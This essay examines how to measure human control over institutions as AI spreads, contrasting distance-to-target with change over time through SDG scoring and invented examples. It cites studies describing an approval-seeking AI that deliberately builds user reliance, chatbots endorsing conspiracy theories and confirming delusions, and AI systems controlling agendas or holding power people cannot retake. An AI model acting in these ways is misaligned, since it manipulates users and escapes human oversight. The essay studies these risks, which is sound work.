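# Measuring human control: distance from a target or change from the past

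## What can a level of human control be compared with?

An indicator is a number or grade that stands for something nobody can observe directly. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now want indicators of human control, which would show how much say people keep over decisions and institutions as machines take on more of the work. An indicator of this kind means little until a reader compares it with something else, such as an earlier figure or a target someone has set. These two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts.

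### Indicators and their reference points

Much of the vocabulary comes from environmental policy. *Environmental indicators* (Smeets and Weterings, 1999), a guide for the European Environment Agency, gives body temperature as an everyday example of an indicator. A reading of 39°C worries a parent because she knows that a healthy child's temperature is about 37°C. Here 37°C is the reference point, the term for whatever we compare an indicator's present value with.

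Another example is the black tern, a marsh bird. An ecologist can count the terns in a wetland, but learns more by comparing the count with that of a similar wetland that people have disturbed less. The reference point can be another place, as it is here, or another time. A historical baseline describes a past state, such as the number of terns in 1970, whereas a target is a norm that states what people ought to reach or keep. Some targets are limits that nobody must exceed, like the maximum concentration of lead in drinking water, and others are levels to aim for, like a literacy rate. The distance to target is the gap between the present value and the target. Analysts usually rescale it to compare indicators measured in different units.

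Smeets and Weterings pair each use with a question. A descriptive indicator is used to answer "What is happening?", without reference to how things should be. A performance indicator is used to answer "Does it matter?" by measuring the distance to a desired situation. According to a fact-sheet model from ISPRA, the Italian environmental institute, every indicator describes, but only some also allow a distance-to-target assessment. That assessment requires someone to set a target, usually a government in environmental policy. Smeets and Weterings remark that official targets are often negotiated compromises, which rarely reflect what the environment can sustain.

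Statisticians routinely use both comparisons. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists "distance to a reference" and the percentage difference between consecutive years as separate methods for putting raw data on a common scale. When Smeets and Weterings reviewed the environmental reports of European countries in 1997, they found descriptive indicators in all of them and performance indicators less often. According to the European Commission (2022), European Union environmental law has since come to require a monitoring method that can track the distance to targets, under the eighth Environment Action Programme.

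### Influence, control and oversight

People who agree that human control matters may still mean different things by it. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares online communities that formed around AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It found that all of the communities used the phrase "human control" but did not share a meaning for it. Where members put agents to work, control meant limits on what an agent may do, while in the more sociable communities it concerned legitimacy, identity and accountability. An indicator built on the first meaning would miss most of what the more sociable communities care about.

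Human influence, the broadest of the ideas discussed here, is the degree to which what people want and decide affects what institutions, markets and machines do. It does not require anyone to be in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of coffee: shoppers in rich countries can count on finding it because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all respond to what shoppers will pay for.

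Human control, in the narrow sense, is the ability of identifiable people to direct, correct or stop a system. An engineer with the authority and the means to shut down a server has this kind of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, prefer a wider definition that also covers much of what counts as influence: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They prefer it because people can lose something they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without any machine seizing it. Two of their observations hold under either definition: control comes in degrees, and a statement about it is incomplete unless it specifies who has control and at what level. For example, a ministry may control its budget while its caseworkers control very little.

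Human oversight is the work of people whom an organisation assigns to watch an AI system and intervene where needed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In their hospital example, software flags possible bleeding in head scans, clinicians use the flags to reach a diagnosis, and a senior radiologist audits the results. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), also refers to people assigned to oversight and requires that they can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems.

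An organisation can have oversight on paper but no control. Gaube and colleagues warn that a poor design creates an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the related point that a person "in the loop", meaning one whose step the process cannot skip, provides no oversight if they approve outputs without judging them.

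People can also have control without much influence, which is harder to see. Every AI system in an economy might obey its operator while the economy as a whole drifts away from what most people want. The phrase "loss of control" usually describes a different problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition from the International AI Safety Report of 2026, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Both concerns surfaced in July 2026, when a scientific panel that advises the United Nations published its first report on AI. The panel's warning was about the machines themselves, that science offers no guarantee that AI will stay under human control, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said that governments and people will have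 less say in the outcome the further AI advances without shared rules (UN News, 2026). His warning was about influence, which a safety test of a single AI system would not measure.

### The argument that made measurement urgent

The fullest case for measuring influence is the gradual disempowerment argument, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. They argue that economies, cultures and states currently produce outcomes that people broadly want, though never completely, and that nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees they will continue to. People keep them doing so partly by explicit acts, which include voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more.

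The mechanism is clearest in states. A state has needed workers to run its economy and administration, taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to defend it, so it has had reasons to educate its population and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship must staff its security services with people, who can refuse orders. The economy depends on people both as workers and as consumers. For more than a century, about 60% of United States GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, so people produce most things for other people and pay for them with wages.

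AI could remove the need for institutions to rely on people. If machines do most of the work, firms no longer have to pay many workers, households lose the income that let their preferences influence the market, and the government gets its revenue from AI profits instead of from taxes on its citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove the risk that a government's police or army will refuse to act. The nearest existing parallel that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue. Such governments tax their citizens little, citizens take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

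Nobody has to plan any of this. A firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. One institution also cannot be trusted to rescue another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it repairs the economic damage, but citizens then depend for their living on a state that needs very little from them. People end up "disempowered", unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to reverse it.

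This argument relies on mechanisms and historical parallels and includes no measured rate of decline. Its one long data series, the American labour share, is used to show stability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls unhindered technical progress highly unlikely, because technology always develops inside a society that can obstruct it. The objection is fair, and if it is right, the loss of human control may be slow or partial, or may not happen. Measurement would still be useful, since a sound indicator would help to show which side is right.

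Measuring a gradual loss of human control requires a scale. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), early writing on AI safety treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which a capable system either remains under human control or does not. An alarm would suit an event of that kind, but gradual erosion calls for repeated measurement, especially since the usual indicators might look excellent while it happens. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which GDP grows, crime falls and elections continue, while human decisions have less and less influence on these outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows for a future in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Counting elections, or officials whose signatures are still required, would not detect that loss.

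### The missing reference points

Kulveit and colleagues call for measurement but acknowledge that, for many of the systems in question, "we lack external reference points" for judging how well the systems serve people. A doctor knows what a normal temperature is from many other people, but there is only one world economy, and nobody has observed a modern civilisation running without human labour. Smaller-scale comparisons are still possible, such as between two offices or between states funded by oil and states funded by taxes, much as an ecologist compares wetlands.

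They suggest some measures anyway, including AI's share of GDP, and then list research questions they cannot answer. One is at what thresholds or tipping points human influence becomes critically compromised. Seventeen months later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeated that question as a research priority and added that, even for military systems, the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. For detection, it proposed methods similar to time-series forecasting and longitudinal studies, which follow the same thing over years. These methods compare the present with the past, so they can reveal a decline even if nobody knows where the threshold lies.

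Inventing a scale does not settle the matter either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses one that runs from 0, no meaningful human agency, to 1, strong effective influence. The ends are clear enough, but a society that scored 0.6 would still not know whether to be alarmed. The paper acknowledges that any such assessment involves normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and that a single value does not show how influence is distributed among people.

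### Two offices

An invented example shows how much the choice of reference point can matter. Two public offices use software to decide on applications for housing benefit. In each, an auditor estimates the share of decisions that an official has the authority, time and information to change. The government's target is 80%.

| Office (invented) | Five years ago | Today | Change | Distance to the 80% target |
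|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | down 20 points | 5 points short |
| B | 20% | 40% | up 20 points | 40 points short |

A looks bad and B looks good when each is compared with its own past, but the reverse is true when they are compared with the target, because A has almost reached it and B is only halfway there. Both calculations are correct. If $x_0$ is the old value, $x_1$ the present one and $T$ the target, then the change is $x_1 - x_0$ and the distance is $T - x_1$. These share only the present value, so they can rank A and B differently.

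The change from the past shows whether human control is declining, as it is in A. The distance from the target shows whether there is enough control, and B has far too little. An inspector who wants to catch a decline early will visit A first, while one looking for applicants who received wrong decisions that no official can correct will go to B, where they make up a larger share of applicants.

Both answers also depend on a choice that is not in the auditor's figures. If the inspector used an earlier baseline year, when A was at 60%, A's fall of 20 points would become a rise of 15. If the government had set the target at 40% instead of 80%, both offices would have met it.

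A baseline can become a target without any new data if someone says that the old level should return or stay. Suppose that the staff of office A demand a return to 95%, the level five years ago. Their demand turns a record of how things stood into a claim about how things ought to stand, and the record alone cannot justify that claim (philosophers call this the is–ought gap).

Environmental agencies openly turn past measurements into targets. One chart that Smeets and Weterings reproduce shows the carbon dioxide emissions per head of EU countries in 1990, together with the maximum acceptable world average if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is to stay at its 1990 level. That level was a measurement until the decision to hold it there made it a target, and the maximum for emissions is a limit derived from that target. Kulveit and colleagues cite the American labour share of 60% to describe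 how the economy has worked, and they expressly decline to argue that present institutions are just. A law that forbade the share to fall below 60% would make that figure a limit too.

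## Which measures of human influence have been proposed, and what do they compare?

Researchers have proposed measures of human influence ranging from national statistics to ratings of private conversations with a chatbot. Some are meaningful only when compared with an earlier figure, while others are compared with a norm, such as what people say they want.

### National statistics

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking several statistics, the best known of which is the labour share. In the economy, they would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount these systems spend without supervision. Their cultural measures include the proportion of widely consumed content that AI produces, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become. In politics, they would track AI's role in legal processes, policy and security,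 as well as the complexity of legislation, a rough indicator of whether people can still understand the law.

None of these measures has a target level, so an analyst can only compare each figure with an earlier one. For the measures of AI use, the earlier figure is close to zero, since until a few years ago AI produced almost none of what people read or watched. The change is therefore roughly the present value, and every increase in the use of AI looks like a loss for people.

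*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard based on the gradual disempowerment argument, collects metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. It has the same difficulty, because anyone who reads these metrics as a measure of disempowerment has to assume that people lose whatever influence AI gains.

A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, disputes that assumption. If everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they may have lost nothing important, and many of them will be glad of the help. Two law firms could have the same adoption figure, with AI drafting 90% of their contracts, while the lawyers in one use the time they save to negotiate better terms for their clients and those in the other sign the drafts unread. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish AI that augments human influence from AI that displaces it among their open questions.

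The post proposes to remedy this by combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. It also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, testing whether overseers notice planted errors, and measuring how well people can predict what a system will do. Prediction matters because people can have many options and still lack power. Someone with a remote control for the universe has little power if they don't know what the buttons do. Similarly, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who picks the best of the pictures an AI offers. Comparing the two artists already relies on a norm, because it means judging the result by what the artist wanted.

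### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) also avoid the adoption problem, by measuring who can settle a decision rather than who does the work. Their paper for RAND, an American research organisation, is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive on losing any one member. The three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition.

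A hypothetical nine-member committee illustrates what such metrics can detect. It decides by simple majority, and AI systems replace its human members one at a time. Any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, here called a winning five, so there are 126 possible winning fives.

| AI members | Human members | Average number of humans in a winning five | Fewest humans in a winning five | Winning fives without a human |
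|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 6 |

The number of human members falls by one in each row and the average falls by a little over 0.5, so a chart of either would show a straight line. With four AI members, every winning group still includes at least one human, but with five, the AI members can outvote the humans on everything. The trend doesn't show where this change happens, but we can identify it by setting a target that every winning group must include a human.

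Even a statistic about coalitions can hide a loss of human control. When the fifth AI member joins, the share of winning groups of five that include a human drops only from 100% to about 99%. But if the five AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, the one group without a human wins every vote.

The target also has to fit the voting rule. If a decision required six votes out of nine, the four humans could block anything the five AI members supported by voting together against it. Requiring four human members would therefore protect people in that committee but not in the original one.

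Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people can lose their place in decisions. The first is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. The second is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the committee has four AI members and two of its five humans leave without replacement, the AI members hold a majority of four votes out of seven, although no AI has gained a seat. The third is agenda control, in which an AI selects the options that reach the people who vote. All nine members could then be human and the table would show nothing wrong. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this practically invisible because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

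The model also includes a terminal state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This state is a reference point to stay away from, rather than a past state or a desired one. Read literally, the definition also covers a country under a human autocrat, so a reader has to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. Boudreaux has AI in mind, and gives reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

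Moon and Boudreaux want to use both kinds of comparison. They recommend that organisations and governments track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time, and Boudreaux says in the interview that the trend matters most. They also recommend that policymakers consider domain-specific minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high, as in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Both would help the committee, because it could see from the trend that a fifth AI seat is coming, and the minimum would require it to refuse that seat.

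These metrics are harder to apply outside a committee with written rules. Few institutions could list their decisive coalitions, and formal membership may not reflect actual influence. A human member who always votes as an AI adviser recommends still counts as a human in the table. The interview mentions simpler measures, including how often people override an AI's recommendation and how long they have to decide. These would help reveal such a member, although few overrides could also mean that the advice is good.

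### A person compared with her earlier self

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person and an AI that can only talk, so the AI affects the world only when the person acts on what it says. The central quantity, $\varepsilon$, is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It can grow with use and fade with disuse. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. Because the directions are usually right, she stops checking them, and a year later she follows them turn by turn and could not reconstruct the route alone.

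Oberman's disempowerment index compares this person with herself at the start. In simplified notation,

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V_{\text{alone}} - V_t$$

where $V_{\text{alone}}$ is how well she could have done at the start without the AI, and $V_t$ is how well she can expect to do from her situation at time $t$, given the AI's influence by then. Both values use her original preferences. In the simplest case, she chooses each day between a hard task that she values and an easy one that she does not. Alone she would always choose the hard task, but the AI always recommends the easy one. If she follows the advice 30% of the time, she loses 30% of what she could have had.

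The index adds two losses and subtracts a credit. The first loss, which Oberman calls displacement, covers past advice that has already led the user into a worse situation, such as a job she would not have chosen. The second, the channel term, covers what she can no longer guarantee from her current situation, because part of her behaviour would follow the AI even if its advice turned bad. The credit is for how much better the actual advice is than the worst possible advice. A helpful AI can make the index negative, so heavy use alone does not count as disempowerment.

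The model's reference point is a fixed historical baseline, which Oberman lists as a limitation because unassisted skill fades with disuse. Suppose the driver could find 90% of her destinations alone at the start, but only 60% after years of following directions. In the model, she still finds 90% whenever she ignores the advice, so the index doesn't reflect her loss of skill. Moving the baseline to 60% would not solve the problem, because the assistant would then appear more useful the more skill she had lost.

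Even this comparison with the past depends on norms. Oberman calls it a normative commitment to measure a person's power by the worst advice the AI could give, whether or not it ever gives it. The idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will. Holding the person's preferences fixed is another normative choice, and it would count a genuine change of mind as a loss. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work.

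The model also has a threshold, as the committee did. It assumes that the AI seeks its user's approval and that users approve more of an AI they already rely on. Building reliance slightly lowers approval at first, so it raises total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the AI's best policy is never to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to build it in sessions of 16. A company that lengthened its sessions slightly would see no warning in its earlier data. Checking $\varepsilon$ once at launch would not help either, because the conversations later change it. A permanent cap on $\varepsilon$ limits the channel term but cannot undo displacement.

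All of this is theory, and Oberman describes the equation for reliance as a caricature simple enough to support proofs. To use the index on real people, a researcher would have to estimate how those people would have fared without AI.

### What workers say they want

A measure based on people's wishes can work without a comparison to the past. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed American workers about how involved they would want to be as AI took on more of their tasks. They devised a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1, the AI does a task entirely on its own. At H3, the person and the AI are equal partners who do better together than either would alone, and at H5, the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues state that higher levels are not inherently better, so H5 is not a target.

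Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated how much human involvement they wanted in tasks from their own jobs. The 844 tasks came from a US Department of Labor database, and all of them were computer work. Then 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement the same tasks required with the technology of the time. The two groups' ratings agreed on only 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5%, and less on about a quarter. H3 was the level that workers most often wanted in 47 of the 104 occupations, and only editors mostly wanted H5. The experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

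The survey asked workers how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they wanted, so the 47.5% does not quite measure unwanted loss of control. A worker who answers H4 where the experts say H2 may want a larger say in the task, or may doubt that AI can do it. Among the 28% of workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work, the most common concern was that they did not trust its accuracy or reliability.

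Involvement also differs from control. For example, a clerk who feeds documents into an AI system all day is continuously involved in its work but may have no control over it.

Even if the workers' answers express wishes, they set a target without showing how far workers are from it, because the survey did not record how much say workers have now. The gap between workers' and experts' ratings cannot replace that missing figure. If AI improves, the experts will lower the level of involvement they consider necessary and the gap will widen, even if nobody's wishes or influence have changed. Shao and colleagues expect the ratings to shift as the technology develops and recommend repeating the survey.

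### Conversations and the user's own values

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use a norm that differs from person to person. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest may ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it, then submit text that misstates her position. That comment does not express her values, even though she can still submit another.

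The definition does not refer to how people managed before AI, so losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, and do not consider them less empowered. In the index, by contrast, the reliance of Oberman's driver on directions counts as a lost guarantee, even if good directions make up for it.

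The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the study's four authors. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. An AI creates this potential when it confirms a user's delusion or writes the messages a user sends to a partner.

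The most common severe problem was the potential for a distorted view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also used the models to look for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed. In 0.018%, users had done something that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these two figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

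The figures are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Errors also matter more when the problem is rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for most of the 0.076%.

The differences between subjects are more informative because they are larger. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Because software development made up about 40% of all conversations, adoption figures would direct attention to programmers, even though the study found little potential for disempowerment in conversations about their work. This supports the objection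 to using adoption figures.

User satisfaction would not be a good measure either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because the users did not know the beliefs were false.

In the same sample, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the high-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the sample includes only people who chose to leave a rating, and that group may have changed over the year. For instance, as chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, users have less reason to leave complaints, and conversations about personal problems make up a larger share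 of the rated conversations. The measured rate could then rise even if chatbots treated their users exactly as before.

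## How is distance to a target scored, and when does it contradict the trend?

Nobody has settled how to score a society's distance from a target for human influence. Statisticians have far more practice scoring distance from the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which United Nations members adopted in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030. The 17 goals contain 169 targets, on topics from hunger to corruption. To find where a country is furthest behind, an analyst has to put deaths per thousand births and tonnes of carbon dioxide on a common scale, and how the analyst builds that scale affects the answer.

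### Two formulas

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, compares each gap with the differences among its members. For an indicator where higher is better, the formula in the OECD's *The methodology behind measuring distance to the SDG targets* (2019) amounts to

$$d = \frac{T - x}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the country's latest value, $T$ is the target and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the members' values are spread. A country that has reached or passed the target scores 0. Where lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way. In Mexico, for example, about 1,300 people in every 100,000 needed treatment for neglected tropical diseases, and the target was close to zero. Mexico's score was 5.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 224, since 1,300 divided by 224 is 5.8.

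The formula needs a number for $T$, and many of the goals do not supply one. Target 3.9, for example, is to "substantially reduce" deaths and illnesses from pollution, with no amount specified. Of the 132 indicators in the OECD study, only 52 had a value in the wording of the goals. The OECD took another 21 from international agreements and expert opinion, such as the World Health Organization's figure of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. For 36 more, it was clear which direction was better but there was no agreed value, so the OECD used the 90th percentile of member countries' performance in 2010. It set no target for the remaining 23 and did not score them.

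The SDG Index covers poor countries as well as rich ones. It appears in the Sustainable Development Report, an annual publication of a research network, and scores countries from 0 to 100. According to the Sustainable Development Report's *Methodology* (2026), the score on each indicator is

$$s = 100 \times \frac{x - L}{T - L}$$

where $L$ is a floor, set at the 2.5th percentile of countries. Suppose that the floor for access to electricity is 20% of the population, an invented figure, and the target is 100%. A country where 80% have electricity then scores $100 \times 60/80 = 75$. It has covered three quarters of the distance from the floor to the target, wherever it happened to start.

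The top of the scale is a numerical target from the goals if there is one. Otherwise it is universal access to the good, or a science-based target such as net-zero greenhouse gas emissions. If none of these applies, it is the average of the five best performers.

### Choices that change the score

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a country's score depend on other OECD members' results. If a country is 10 points short on two indicators, and the standard deviation is 5 on one and 20 on the other, its distances are 2.0 and 0.5. The OECD reasons that a wide spread shows more room for improvement. But if other members fall further behind and the spread widens, the country's distance shrinks even though its own results have not changed.

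The Mexican score is an extreme case. If 35 of 36 countries were exactly at the target and one was not, the standard deviation would be about a sixth of that country's gap, so its score would be about 6 whether 1,300 people in 100,000 needed treatment or 650. Mexico's score of 5.8 is close to that, so a large improvement in Mexican health could barely have changed it.

The OECD removed Mexico from the data to test how much an outlier affects other countries' scores. The distance rose by more than 0.1 standard deviations only for Turkey, Israel and Australia. The OECD took this as reassurance, but the test was easy to pass because most members had already reached the target, and their gap of zero stays zero whatever it is divided by.

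The SDG Index has a similar weakness at the bottom of its scale. Raising the invented floor for electricity from 20% to 40% would lower the country's score from 75 to 67. Countries below the floor all score 0, so one that raised access from 5% to 19% would get no credit under the original floor. The index caps scores at the target so that a country can't make up for hunger with exceptionally fast internet. However, this means a country's performance can decline without lowering its score, as long as it stays above the target.

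Neither formula can reverse the order of two countries on a single indicator, because each only stretches or shifts the scale. They can at most create ties. Averaging several indicators can change the order, and the result then depends on the weights. The SDG Index weights every goal equally because the experts it consulted did not agree on which goals deserved more. Each goal therefore counts for about 6% of the total, and an indicator in a goal with four indicators counts three times as much as one in a goal with twelve.

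Averages can also hide a low score among high ones. A country that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on a goal's four indicators averages 70. The report's colour-coded dashboards avoid this by using only the two worst indicators for each goal, though a goal turns red only if both are red.

Averaging over countries raises the same problem. The OECD weights its members by population. D'Orazio and Gennari, statisticians writing for the UN's food and agriculture agency, object in *A note on assessing progress towards the SDG targets* that this lets a few very large countries dominate the result. They give the example of undernourishment in 2018, when Eastern Asia as a region had met the target but two of its five countries had neither met it nor come very close.

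Targets borrowed from the best performers are especially suspect. In the OECD study, the median distance was 0.6 standard deviations for targets in the goals themselves, 0.9 for those from other agreements and 1.1 for the borrowed ones. The OECD concludes that the borrowed targets are generally more ambitious. A government that ranked its problems by distance might therefore rank first a problem that has no internationally agreed target. D'Orazio and Gennari would not borrow targets at all, since in their view policymakers define targets and statisticians should only assess progress towards them.

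The drawback of refusing is that an indicator without a target has to be left out. Miola and Schiltz (2019), in *Measuring sustainable development goals performance*, compared several methods on the 28 countries then in the European Union. They could find targets for only 85 of 145 indicators, and for only 3 of the 11 on climate action. For climate action, the country ranking based on the 3 indicators with targets was negatively correlated with the ranking based on all 11.

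Overall, the choice of indicators affected the rankings more than the choice of formula. With the same indicators, the OECD's formula and a simple average ranked countries almost identically on most goals. But Slovakia and Luxembourg moved by 15 to 20 places depending on the combination of method and indicators, while Italy and Portugal hardly moved. A government in Luxembourg's position could support very different accounts of its record by choosing among respectable methods.

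### Level against trend

None of these formulas uses a past value, so a country can have a poor score and a good trend. Ethiopia ranks 141st in the 2026 SDG Index, with 56.3 points. But *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ethiopia has gained 9.7 points since 2015 on a shorter index of 17 indicators, the most of any large country. Rich countries generally started higher and have made limited progress.

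A region can also score well on distance while its trend is poor. In D'Orazio and Gennari's figures, Latin America and the Caribbean was "very close" to the undernourishment target in 2018, but 82% of its countries had not met the target and were not on track to meet it. The SDG Index flags such cases by putting an orange arrow beside the good score of a country that meets a target but has declined since 2015, because it may not meet the target for much longer.

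A trend can also be too slow to matter. The OECD judges trends by rank correlation, which measures how consistently an indicator rises or falls over time, and counts a statistically significant correlation above 0.20 as progress. However, an indicator that rises by a tenth of a point every year for ten years has a perfect correlation of 1.0, even though it has moved by only one point. The test can identify a trend's direction, but judging whether the trend is fast enough requires comparing its pace with the distance left to the target.

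The United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) describes a measure that makes this comparison:

$$r = \frac{\hat{x}_{2030} - x_{2015}}{T - x_{2015}}$$

The assessment calculates how much the indicator would change by 2030 if it kept growing or shrinking at the same percentage rate each year. It then divides that expected change by the change needed between 2015 and 2030. Where there is no target value, it uses the yearly rate of improvement instead.

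| Category | With a target: expected share of the needed change | Without a target: improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| On track or target met | 95% or more | 2% or more |
| Moderate progress | 50% to 95% | 1.25% to 2% |
| Marginal progress | 10% to 50% | 0.5% to 1.25% |
| Stagnation | 0% to 10% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Regression | below 0% | getting worse |

When there is no target, the right-hand column uses a standard speed instead, which may have little to do with what the world needs. For example, the data on the genetic diversity of crops and livestock received the top grade under this rule, but experts lowered it by one grade because the world is still far from maintaining that diversity among farm animals.

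ESCAP, the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, reports progress so far and expected progress side by side. Progress so far is the share of the distance from the starting value to the target that the region has already covered. Expected progress is the share it will have covered by 2030 if the trend continues. For example, if 60% of households had safe water in 2015 and 80% in 2025, and the target is 100%, progress so far is 50%. If access keeps rising by two percentage points a year, it will reach 90% in 2030, so expected progress is 75%. The region has made a real gain but will still miss the target if the trend continues.

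Asia and the Pacific has made gains in health and against poverty, but at its current pace it will miss 103 of the 117 targets that ESCAP can measure, according to UN Sri Lanka's press release *88% of sustainable development targets will not be met* (2026). When a goal has no numerical target, some UN regional commissions derive one from the average pace of their region's best performers. The United Nations does not do this globally, partly because the best performers' pace might be unrealistic for other countries.

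The latest official count covers 139 of the 169 targets. According to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), 36% (about 50 targets) are on track or making moderate progress, 49% (about 68) are moving too slowly, and 15% (about 21) have fallen below their 2015 level. VOV World's *Five years to go UN sounds alarm on SDG progress* reported similar shares for 2025, at 35%, 48% and 18%. The 48% was made up of 31% with marginal gains and 17% with no progress.

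The 36% overstates progress because it includes targets making "moderate progress", which the world will miss unless it speeds up. Fuller and colleagues find only 16.5% of targets on track, but they use different indicators, leave out moderate progress, and require improvement in the most recent data as well as since 2015. The official count also mixes two reference points, the 2015 level and the target. A target counts in the 15% if the world has gone backwards on it since 2015, however close the world still is to meeting it, while the other groups also depend on the target.

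### The dispute over the Millennium Development Goals

The choice between distance and trend had already caused an argument over the Millennium Development Goals, which preceded the SDGs and ran until 2015. The economist Easterly (2009) argued in *How the Millennium Development Goals Are Unfair to Africa* that the targets' design made African successes look like failures. Some targets required every country to reach the same level, such as primary school for all children, and African countries had further to go. Others required a proportional cut, which is harder to achieve from a high starting point.

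The target for child mortality was to cut it by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. The two countries below are invented, and the figures are deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births.

| | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 180 | 15 |
| 2000 | 165 | 9 |
| 2015 | 120 | 5 |
| Fall, 1990 to 2015 | 60 (one third) | 10 (two thirds) |
| Average yearly fall before 2000 | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| Average yearly fall after 2000 | 2.1% | 3.8% |

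P fails and Q succeeds, although P has 60,000 fewer deaths per million births than at its 1990 rate and Q has only 10,000 fewer. The verdict also depends on whether one counts deaths or survivors. Survival rises by about 7% in P, from 820 to 880 per 1,000, and by 1% in Q, from 985 to 995. Easterly raised the same problem about drinking water, where the target was to halve the share of people without a safe supply.

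The starting date made the target even harder for P to reach. Governments agreed on the goals after 2000 but measured progress from 1990, so a country that had done badly in the 1990s was already behind schedule. To reach 60 deaths per 1,000 by 2015, P's death rate would have had to fall 6.5% a year from 2000, faster than Q's fell in either period.

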